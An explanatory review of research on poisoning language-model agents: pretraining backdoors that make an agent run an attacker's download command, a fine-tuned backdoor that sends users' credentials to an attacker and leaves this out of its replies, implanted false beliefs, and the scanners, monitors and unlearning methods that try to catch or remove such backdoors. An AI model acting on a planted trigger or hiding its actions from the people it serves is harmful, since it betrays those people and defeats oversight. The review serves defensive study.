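*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor makes the agent run a command that downloads and starts a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the possible damage isn't limited to what the attacker planned when the model was trained.

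The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text, or about half a million short documents. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent. The training consisted of fine-tuning on computer tasks and general conversations, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning, in which a program checked whether the agent's commands had completed the task. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about these steps.

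One study compared two triggers. The first was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The second was any file path containing a certain company's name. A user at that company could easily include such a path in a request, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the model's release.

They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were invented transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a manual or a note about a software change, and stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command.

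For each test request, the researchers ran the agent 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared in at least one response. They also calculated how often a single response contained the command. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured after all the clean post-training.

| Trigger | Parameters (billions) | Stated rule: success within 32 attempts (%) | Stated rule: success in one attempt (%) | Example transcripts: success within 32 attempts (%) |
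|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 | 13.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 | 51.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary file path | 4 | 92.7 | 50.9 | 3.2 |
| Rare string | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Rare string | 1.7 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Rare string | 4 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The 32-attempt figure is relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many users. The single-attempt figure measures the risk for a single request, which for the largest model is 50.9 per cent with the ordinary path and 1.8 per cent with the rare string. The rare string also seems to have worked much better on some requests than on others. If every request had carried the same 1.8 per cent risk per attempt, 32 attempts would have produced the command for roughly 40 per cent of requests instead of 10.5 per cent.

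The large gap between the triggers may be partly due to the tasks. Requests with the ordinary path asked the agent to set something up, which often involves downloading a program. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately left out requests to download or install anything.

Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate with the ordinary path was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. Before these steps, the rate averaged only 30 per cent and ranged from 1 to 85 per cent between training runs, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use. The backdoor became reliable once fine-tuning taught the model that format. A developer who tested the model straight after pretraining could therefore have missed the backdoor,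 even when using the right trigger.

The poisoned models performed normally on tests of general ability. After pretraining, those with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, they were also about as good as an unpoisoned model at choosing the right command for ordinary computer tasks. None of these tests contained the trigger, and without it the poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command in the computer-task test.

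### Why stated rules and larger models gave stronger backdoors

Documents describing a behaviour worked much better than examples of it. To explain this, Hu and colleagues suggest that a transcript teaches the model how to respond to a certain kind of message. Clean fine-tuning then supplies thousands of better responses to similar messages, which may overwrite the first pattern. A document that states a rule teaches something more like a fact, which the model can apply in situations the document never described. Clean fine-tuning shows the agent how to use its tools, but contains nothing to indicate that the rule is false.

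Format may matter as well. The attacker could not know how the developer would lay out conversations, so the transcripts used 32 publicly known layouts, none of which was used in post-training. The stated rules did not depend on a layout. They were also more varied, with 50 writing styles compared with 20 for the transcripts. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed.

The backdoor was stronger in larger models, although all three sizes trained on the same amount of text and poison. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at keeping a rarely seen association through post-training. The trend is clear in the averages, but individual runs varied widely. With 1.7 billion parameters and the ordinary path, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 24 to 84 per cent.

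Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they planted a preference for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, preference for the attacker's chosen company rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. When the poison was plain prose without speaker labels, none of the increase remained in the largest model.

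The difference may come from what the attackers were trying to teach. Ordinary web text often discusses Boeing and Airbus, and some of it would contradict the planted preference, but none of it covers how an agent should respond to an attacker's rare string. Graf and colleagues also used only 40 different poisoned examples for each pair of companies, while Hu and colleagues generated documents on thousands of topics. Larger models are therefore not necessarily easier to poison in every way.

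### Number or share

Souly and colleagues give good evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share when the behaviour is simple. The main experiment by Hu and colleagues can't settle the question for agent actions, because every model trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison. They did add some single runs in which larger models trained on more text. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the results were:

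| Parameters (billions) | Poisoned share of the data (%) | Success within 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 | 0.025 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.8 |

The three success rates differ, although they should be similar if only the number of poisoned documents mattered. The smallest model also doesn't have the highest rate, as it should if only the share of poisoned documents mattered. Chance probably explains much of the pattern. The model with 1.7 billion parameters did worse in the main experiment, averaging 4.0 per cent, although its training data contained about ten times as many poisoned documents.

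With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed completely in all five runs. Souly and colleagues used documents about eight times as long, so a fairer comparison with their result is the runs with 2,500 documents, which contained about as much poisoned text. In those runs, the model with 4 billion parameters produced the command for 1.4 per cent of requests containing the rare string, and the smaller models did so for 0.1 per cent or less. A backdoor that triggers an action and has to survive post-training seems to need much more poison than one that produces gibberish and is measured straight after pretraining.

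In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) separately tested the effects of the number of poisoned examples and their share of the fine-tuning data. In their scenario, the attacker trains a model and publishes it for others to download. The trigger is a date in a chosen year. When the agent's instructions include such a date, the agent does what the user asked but also sends the user's login credentials to the attacker.

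The 161 training runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor counted as installed if the agent sent the credentials in at least 90 per cent of conversations with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and 750 did not reliably install the backdoor even when they made up almost half of the data. Installation became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Close to the threshold, chance had a large effect. Four runs on the same mixture of data ended with almost the same training error, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

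The backdoor stayed hidden more reliably when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones. In that case, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor sent the credentials in no more than 2 per cent of conversations without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models met that threshold. The other 20 had learned to send the credentials but not to limit this to conversations with the trigger date.

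Share also affects how well a model writes in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with matching clean ones on ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately

Δ(ε) ≈ C ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. They used larger shares than most backdoor studies and did not test for backdoors. But the formula fits with the normal benchmark scores in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, since a very small share should cause very little general damage.

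An attacker who has planted enough poisoned documents therefore gains nothing by also controlling a large share of the training data. In an agent's memory, a long harmless history kept poisoned entries out of most searches. Extra clean training data gives much less protection against a fixed number of poisoned documents.

### Actions that the agent leaves out of its reply

The agents in the SilentCall experiments also left what they had done out of their replies. When the trigger was present, they sent the credentials in at least 99.6 per cent of conversations, and when they always chose the most probable next token, none of their replies mentioned it. This omission came from training. When the researchers gave the original model a conversation in which the same action had already taken place, it mentioned the action more than 90 per cent of the time.

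Pallakonda and colleagues made each poisoned example by inserting a harmful action into a clean conversation and leaving the assistant's reply unchanged. Because these replies described only the legitimate work, the model learned to leave the harmful action out of its own replies without having to be rewarded for secrecy.

In the MemGhost tests, asking the agent to report what it had checked and done exposed nearly all attacks on one system. That may work less well on an agent that has learned in training to leave the harmful action out of its report.

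## How a model treats a claim it was trained on and one it was given

An employee who doubts a payment would naturally start by asking the office assistant whether it is sure of the account number. This check should work better if the claim is in the assistant's notes than if it is in the model's weights. The model can compare a note with what it learned in training, but a claim it was trained on is already part of what it learned.

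In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false facts in both ways and measured belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. Most of their tests used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and 24 false facts.

The researchers supplied a fact in the prompt by having another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and using the most effective one. They trained a fact in through synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also tried editing facts directly in the weights, but this rarely produced a coherent belief.

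Synthetic document fine-tuning is a research tool, but an attacker who poisons training data relies on the same process. In these experiments, models usually came to treat a false fact as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, many more than the 250 documents that taught models to produce gibberish. The fine-tuning was also the last stage of training, so the results do not show whether the false facts would survive later training on clean data.

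### Three tests of belief depth

In one test, the researchers checked whether the model used the false fact in related work. For the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked for a smart-oven program, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. A judging model decided whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompted and trained-in facts both did well, so the two are hard to tell apart during ordinary work.

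When the researchers challenged the model, it mostly kept the false facts it had been trained on but often abandoned those given in its prompt. In one test, they warned it that its fine-tuning had included something false and told it to answer from common sense. In others, they asked it to find the error in a passage based on the false fact, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. One false fact was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022. After the warning, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it, but the trained model repeated the false result.

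More reasoning did not help much. Slocum and colleagues trained six false facts into Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one answer it recalled that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning what they already believe.

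The remaining test used the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, was trained on the activations for ordinary statements to predict whether a statement is true. It classified most of the false facts as true, whether they came from the prompt or from training.

The researchers then built a stricter probe. They put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained the probe to separate falsehoods from truths, including the implanted ones, always testing it on a fact it had not seen. The probe detected the prompted falsehoods and most of the trained-in ones, missing only false events from around the date when the model's original training data ended. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because the synthetic documents may leave traces of their own. For example, these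 documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

The results depended heavily on how plausible the false fact was:

| Type of false fact | Example | Used in practical tasks (prompted or trained in) | Survived challenges (trained in) | Caught by the stricter probe (trained in) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cut-off | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect | Usually | Usually | None |
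| Event before the cut-off | Kansas voters approved the 2022 amendment | Usually | Usually | 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Usually | All |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Sometimes | All |

On most measures, the probability that the untrained model assigned to the false answer explained about 60 per cent of the variation in how well training worked.

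*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that tests like these may not distinguish belief from role-play. Its author told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model scored 100 per cent on four belief tests from earlier research, and almost as high with an added warning about false fine-tuning.

Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that false facts were true, but it dropped many of them when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, it also relied on subtly false claims and false past events much less than the trained model did. Training therefore seems to do more than start a role-play, though a high score on simple questions is weak evidence of that. For the supplier's payment, the difference matters only if somebody challenges the account number, because an assistant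 that was only pretending would also send the money.

### Why the source of a training document mattered little

People usually consider who is making a surprising claim. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the source also matters when a model is trained on such a claim, by rewriting the synthetic documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody recognisable. The model adopted the false facts about equally strongly in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Whether the documents stated the fact clearly and agreed with one another mattered much more.

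Even an explicit warning often failed to stop the model from absorbing a false claim during training. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, and in another version the notice also listed the errors. These notices weakened the model's belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked about a document, the model could easily recognise from the notice that it was false, but it still absorbed the claim when trained on it. Only training on conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend prevented this for every type of claim.

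A forged document in the company's training data would therefore not need a convincing letterhead if enough other documents agreed with it. The experiment did not test the harder case, in which reliable and unreliable documents in the same collection contradict each other. Still, a developer should not count on training to make a model discount claims from anonymous web pages. A memory entry can at least carry a label with its origin, which the model can read when it uses the entry.

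### When a model names its source

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) examined whether a model presents a fact as its own knowledge or as something it read. They put a false fact in a marked field in Qwen3-8B's system prompt, then gave the model tasks and questions that depended on it. They counted the model as believing the fact only if it acted as if the fact were true and neither its answer nor its written reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source.

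The ordinary model scored near zero on all the tests of related use. When it followed the false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. It did this less consistently in a separate test on 80 facts, where it followed the false fact in 30 per cent of responses and, in 8 per cent, did so without naming the prompt. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact presented it as their own knowledge.

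The researchers then read the activations with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations partway through the model into words. At each layer, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". The table gives the average count just after the model had read the fact.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
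| Ordinary | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary | False | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |

The lens showed no more sign of falsity for the false fact trained into the fine-tuned model than for a true fact in the ordinary model. The fine-tuned model's activations still showed signs of falsity for other false facts, though weaker ones than in the ordinary model.

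The ordinary model also dropped the false facts easily when challenged. The researchers asked it about each one, then told it twice that reliable sources disagreed. Its answers affirmed the fact at first and after both rebuttals in only 0.6 per cent of conversations.

### A model trained to blur the difference

Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed in the marked field, so that researchers could study its behaviour in invented situations without retraining it each time. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of them false, with the relevant fact in the field before each document. They then tested it on false facts it had not been trained on.

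The lens count was almost the same for a new false fact in the field (0.013) as for a true one (0.010). The model kept asserting the false fact through both rebuttals in 47 per cent of conversations, and in 55 per cent after a further stage of training that rewarded it for using the fact without mentioning the source. Models fine-tuned directly on one fact resisted rebuttal even better.

These models could also invent details to defend a false fact. The researchers gave a model based on OLMo-2-7B the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a question mentioned that, according to Apple's own history, the company was founded in Cupertino in 1976, the model made up a 2006 rebranding to explain the discrepancy.

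Training can therefore teach a model to treat part of its input as its own knowledge. The effect also spread beyond the marked field. For false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, the lens count fell from 1.74 in the ordinary model to 0.31–0.34 in the trained ones. A developer who trains an assistant to use its memories without mentioning where they came from might accidentally weaken its doubts about them. An attacker with access to the training data might do this deliberately and plant false notes later.

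The blurring may be incomplete. The reward penalised any mention of the source, so the extra training may have taught the model not to mention the prompt without making it believe the fact more deeply. A larger version with 27 billion parameters followed the facts about 90 per cent of the time, but the share of cases in which it did so without naming the prompt was at most 20 per cent. Recent events were also harder to blur than other facts. Sutradhar and Roger think this is because the model had no prior information about them and so attributed them to the prompt.

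### How far a model can check itself

These results suggest that an assistant with a poisoned note about the supplier's account can report that the number comes from a note, and will probably stop using it when an accountant objects. An assistant with poisoned weights may insist on the number and invent reasons for it. However, the assistant with the note is less dependable than this suggests, for several reasons.

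An ordinary model can identify a false claim about gravity as implausible because its training data covers physics, but that data contains nothing about a private company's bank account. Events after the training cut-off pose the same problem. Slocum and colleagues found that Llama, even without any implanted fact, often favoured the false version of such events because the true ones were surprising. Checking plausibility therefore offers little protection for private facts. The model's habit of naming a source matters more, but it helps only if the note still records the email it came from.

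A note worded as the user's own wish may be even harder to question. Other records could contradict a false claim about a bank account, but not a preference for sending invoices to a certain address. None of these experiments tested a false memory of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, which tested nine models on 18 ways of expressing a belief. How well the models acknowledged a user's mistaken belief depended on its phrasing, so the phrasing of a memory may matter too.

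A fact in a system prompt also only approximates a retrieved memory, which may arrive mid-task as a search result. When Slocum and colleagues presented the same detailed account in different ways, it influenced models least in the system prompt and most as a web search result. Experiments with system prompts may therefore overstate how readily an agent would doubt its notes. Being able to question a claim also helps little if nothing prompts the agent to do so, and in the tests of dormant memories, agents often acted on retrieved entries without questioning them.

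A model with poisoned weights can sometimes still detect the false claim when it checks its own work. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when researchers asked it to criticise a passage containing it. Telling a model that another model had written the passage sometimes helped it find the error. An attacker can avoid this weakness by choosing a believable falsehood, such as a change of bank account.

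Asking a model to name its own false beliefs is less promising. Slocum and colleagues told models that their recent fine-tuning had included false information and asked them to identify it. Some models mentioned the implanted fact, but they did so about equally often when the researchers described the information as true. They were recalling a subject that was frequent in training and showed no sign of recognising it as false. They almost stopped mentioning it when the researchers mixed ordinary web pages into the training data and marked the synthetic documents with a special prefix. Asking about "surprising beliefs" worked better, but only because the synthetic documents had often presented the fact as surprising. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced introspection adapters, a technique for training a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning.

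Training a model on one false fact may also make it worse at judging other claims. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including minerals, rivers and companies that the researchers had made up. On average, the ordinary model gave the invented things a 0.8 per cent probability of being real. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact gave them 34 per cent, although their confidence in real things hardly changed.

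Outside evidence changed a trained-in belief more than self-examination did. When Slocum and colleagues gave a model trained on a false fact a search result containing the true account, it used the false fact much less. But a search result containing the false account had a similarly strong effect on the ordinary model, even though that model had learned the truth in training. Showing the assistant the supplier's signed contract might therefore correct a poisoned account number, but a forged contract could also make an unpoisoned assistant abandon the right one.

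## Finding and removing each kind of poison

Suppose a supplier complains about an unpaid invoice, and the company finds that the office assistant sent the money to the thief. An investigator first needs to know whether the false account number is in the memory store or in the model's weights. She can repeat the request with the memory store switched off. If the assistant stops giving the thief's number, the number was probably in the store. If it still gives the number, and the number isn't anywhere in its context, the number is probably in the weights.

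The test request should match the original exactly, including the attached invoice, because a backdoor won't activate without its trigger. She also needs to repeat it many times, because one correct answer doesn't rule out a backdoor. The strongest one that Hu and colleagues planted in an agent activated in only about half of single attempts.

### Searching and restoring a memory store

If the poison is in a text store, the investigator can search for the account number and read every entry that contains it. This would find the note from the supplier email but miss a saved routine that tells the assistant to take account numbers from the latest email, because the routine contains no number.

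Snapshots can reveal entries she wouldn't think to search for. A snapshot is a copy of the whole store at one time. She can compare two snapshots to list every entry the assistant added, changed or deleted in between. If it overwrote the supplier's real account number, an old snapshot may be the only place in the system that still has it. The comparison doesn't show which version is true, so she has to check the changes against something outside the store, such as the supplier's contract.

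She can then delete the false entries or roll the store back to an earlier snapshot. Deletion keeps the assistant's other notes, but also any false entry she overlooked. A rollback removes everything saved since the snapshot, including useful notes, and works only if the snapshot is older than the poison. The date of the theft is a poor guide to when the poison was saved, because the assistant in the supplier story saved the note three weeks before using it, and a false entry could go unused for much longer.

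Even a rollback can leave some of the damage in place. The assistant may have written new entries after acting on the false one, and it may have passed the number to other agents with their own memory stores, so the investigator has to look for those entries and copies too. The email may also still be in the inbox, where the assistant could read it again and save the same note.

A log of memory searches can show which sessions retrieved the false note, and so where to look for anything derived from it. The log is less useful for finding the note itself, because the assistant also looks up a supplier's details before an honest payment. Agents such as Hermes load their saved memory automatically, so there is no search to log.

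### How well detectors catch memory attacks

Dash and colleagues tested whether four existing defences against prompt injection could stop a false claim before the assistant saves it, using attacks from their benchmark and harmless inputs. They also retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning. In the table, "obvious" attacks contain a recognisable pattern, such as a command to remember something or a claim repeated many times. "Plain" attacks look like ordinary content, such as a false fact or an invented past success.

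| Detector | All attacks caught (%) | Harmless inputs flagged (%) | Obvious attacks caught (%) | Plain attacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38 | 0.3 | 52 | 18 |
| DataFilter | 23 | 53 | 29 | 11 |
| CommandSans | 52 | 45 | 68 | 28 |
| PromptArmor | 68 | 1 | 84 | 43 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48 | 5 | 48 | 47 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61 | 9 | 73 | 43 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 62 | 3 | 74 | 42 |

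PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model to inspect the text, did best. But because most incoming text is harmless, even a false alarm rate of 1 per cent produces many false alarms. If one input in a thousand were an attack, then in 100,000 inputs PromptArmor would catch about 68 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Somebody would have to check roughly fifteen harmless inputs for every attack found.

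Training the filters on memory attacks had mixed results. PIGuard became much better at catching plain attacks but slightly worse at catching obvious ones, and it flagged more harmless inputs. PromptArmor became slightly worse on every measure. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from filtering the input rather than from how the filters were trained.

They recommend checking each proposed memory entry against what the agent is authorised to store and do. For example, a rule that payment details may come only from the finance department's records would block the thief's note, even if its wording seemed innocent.

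The model's internal activity may also help identify an attack. Pulipaka and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input affects the model's next token. In successful attacks, the model gave more attention to the hostile text relative to the rest of the document. This happened in all the vulnerable models they analysed, although the signal's location within the model varied. They used the same attack text in every document, so it is unclear whether one polite false sentence would also stand out.

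### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

If a poisoned model produces the attacker's intended output only when a trigger phrase is present, the investigator has to find that phrase, and there are far too many possible phrases to try them all.

A scanner from Microsoft narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce its own training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, then has it continue in 510 different ways. It collects strings that recur in the results and scores each one as a possible trigger:

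L(x) = average over test prompts p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

Here x is the candidate string, and γ, δ and ζ weight the terms. L_attn measures how much attention the rest of the prompt gives to x. It is low for a trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the request. L_ent measures the model's uncertainty about its answer, which falls when the trigger leads to a fixed reply. L_div is low when x makes the model's usual answer improbable. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour.

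The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20 per cent.

The scanner can often activate the backdoor with only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. However, an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

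The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but its final check depends on the kind of behaviour being sought. The researchers used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. An investigator looking for diverted payments would probably need to devise another. The method also assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning and that the model memorised the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

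If the investigator has the model from before fine-tuning, she can examine what the fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Harmless fine-tuning also changes some tokens' scores a great deal, so the method compares each score with those from several clean fine-tuned models:

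z(t) = (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

s(t) is the score of token t in the suspect model, and μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean ones. The token with the highest z(t) is the best candidate for part of the trigger.

On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top candidate belonged to the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when Khilar trained models to hide this trace, the method failed completely, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The method may also work less well on large models. Khilar cites an earlier method of classifying weights that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only somewhat better than chance at 7 billion.

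Other methods compare the activations of two models. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for those on which the activations differ most:

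s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖, summed over the layers

h(x) stands for a model's activations at one layer on prompt x. Prompts merely related to the trigger also tend to score highly, so the investigator can learn its subject without guessing the exact wording. If the highest scores all came from questions about supplier invoices, for example, she would know where to look.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and measured how close the most relevant ones came to the top, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The rankings scored 0.88 and 0.91 on two 7-billion-parameter models with backdoors from poisoned preference data, compared with about 0.31 for a random order. On a model with an arbitrary marker as its trigger, the score was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. A language model that had no information about the backdoors generated the prompts, but the researchers had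 asked it to include a few subjects close to the triggers. In their tests, an attacker who tried to hide the difference in activations also weakened the backdoor.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used the differences between a 360-million-parameter model's activations before and after fine-tuning to look for a single internal feature that would identify inputs containing the trigger. One feature flagged 25 per cent of those inputs and no harmless ones. This was the most the test allowed, because a feature could flag only 125 of the 2,500 inputs and 500 contained the trigger. However, the study covered only one backdoor, with 40 per cent of the training data poisoned.

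A company could also monitor the model's activations while it is in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which simple classifiers identified inputs that would activate a backdoor without having been shown the trigger. Given one triggered and one ordinary input, the classifiers would score the triggered one higher more than 99 per cent of the time. Such a monitor could stop a payment when the trigger arrived, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that it might miss a backdoor trained to evade it.

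Triggers defined by meaning are harder to reconstruct than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which circumstances activated a backdoor whose effect they already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

All these methods require access to the model's weights or activations. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that its scanner can't examine a proprietary model that customers reach only through an online service. If the office assistant runs on such a model, the investigator has to rely on the provider to apply these methods.

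### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners won't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious company that trains a classifier for a customer can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test will find. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could keep a secret key that shows how to change a few details of any application so that the model approves it.

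The strength of the result depends on what the bank can examine. If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the company can add such a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures. Without the key, the bank can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. If the bank can read all the weights, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network. In that case, the company follows the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. According to Khilar, later researchers extended undetectability to larger image models and to a class of deep networks.

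The thief in the supplier story has much less power than this company, because he can plant documents but can't choose the random numbers or edit the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that the difference matters. Let V be the attacker's rule for which inputs count as triggers, and S a set of examples labelled according to V. If training on S installs the backdoor, the defender can run the same training on similar examples and obtain a working test for triggers:

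h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Train(S) is the resulting model, and B is 1 if its backdoor responds to input x and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The defender could learn the attacker's secret rule whenever the model could, and both did no better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

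The proof also covers poisoned preference data, but it assumes that the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and it gives no method for getting them. An investigator with one diverted payment has only one labelled example, so she may be unable to recover the trigger even though it is recoverable in principle.

### Why removing the poisoned examples may not be enough

Finding the trigger doesn't remove the backdoor. Khilar reset every weight in which the trigger had left a trace to its original value, but the model still gave the attacker's preferred answer to 97 per cent of test prompts containing the trigger. Similarly, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, the internal features that identified the trigger did not necessarily control the response. Blocking the trigger phrase is also unreliable. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors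 using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that substitute words could activate backdoors too.

Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of chosen training examples without training the whole model again. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers use the term for two different goals. Let D be the training data, A(D) the model trained on it, and F the poisoned examples that the investigator has found. "Untraining" aims for a model like

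A(D without F)

If F_all is the full set of examples that teach the unwanted behaviour, "unlearning" aims for a model like

A(D without F_all)

The two goals are the same only if the investigator has found every poisoned example. Suppose 300 documents in the company's training data give the thief's account as the supplier's, and the investigator finds 200 of them. Even a perfect untraining method would leave the model trained on the other 100, which might be enough for it to keep giving the thief's account number.

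*Delta-Influence* (2024) cites work by Pawelczyk and colleagues on how hard it is to correct a model when some of the manipulated data remains unknown. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that even retraining from scratch fails in that case, because the remaining poison puts the trigger back. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that trying to train a backdoor away could make it harder to detect. *MUBox* (2025) found that even when the poisoned data was known, how well unlearning worked in image classifiers varied widely with the type of attack.

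Some unlearning methods redirect a backdoor instead of removing it. A common one, gradient ascent, reverses normal training on the poisoned examples, so the attacker's chosen answer becomes less probable. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) explains that this makes the other answers more probable without teaching the model to ignore the trigger. An assistant treated this way might still respond to the invoice code by replacing the thief's account number with another wrong one.

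Their alternative trains the model to give the same answer with and without the suspected trigger. They tested it on 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, using text classifiers with 66 million to about 7 billion parameters. They also retrained each model on clean data and measured the gap between the repaired and retrained models' accuracy on triggered inputs. They report that their method did best in 30 of the 45 cases. In one case the gap was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the best competing method. In another it was 31.7 points, so the repair had largely failed.

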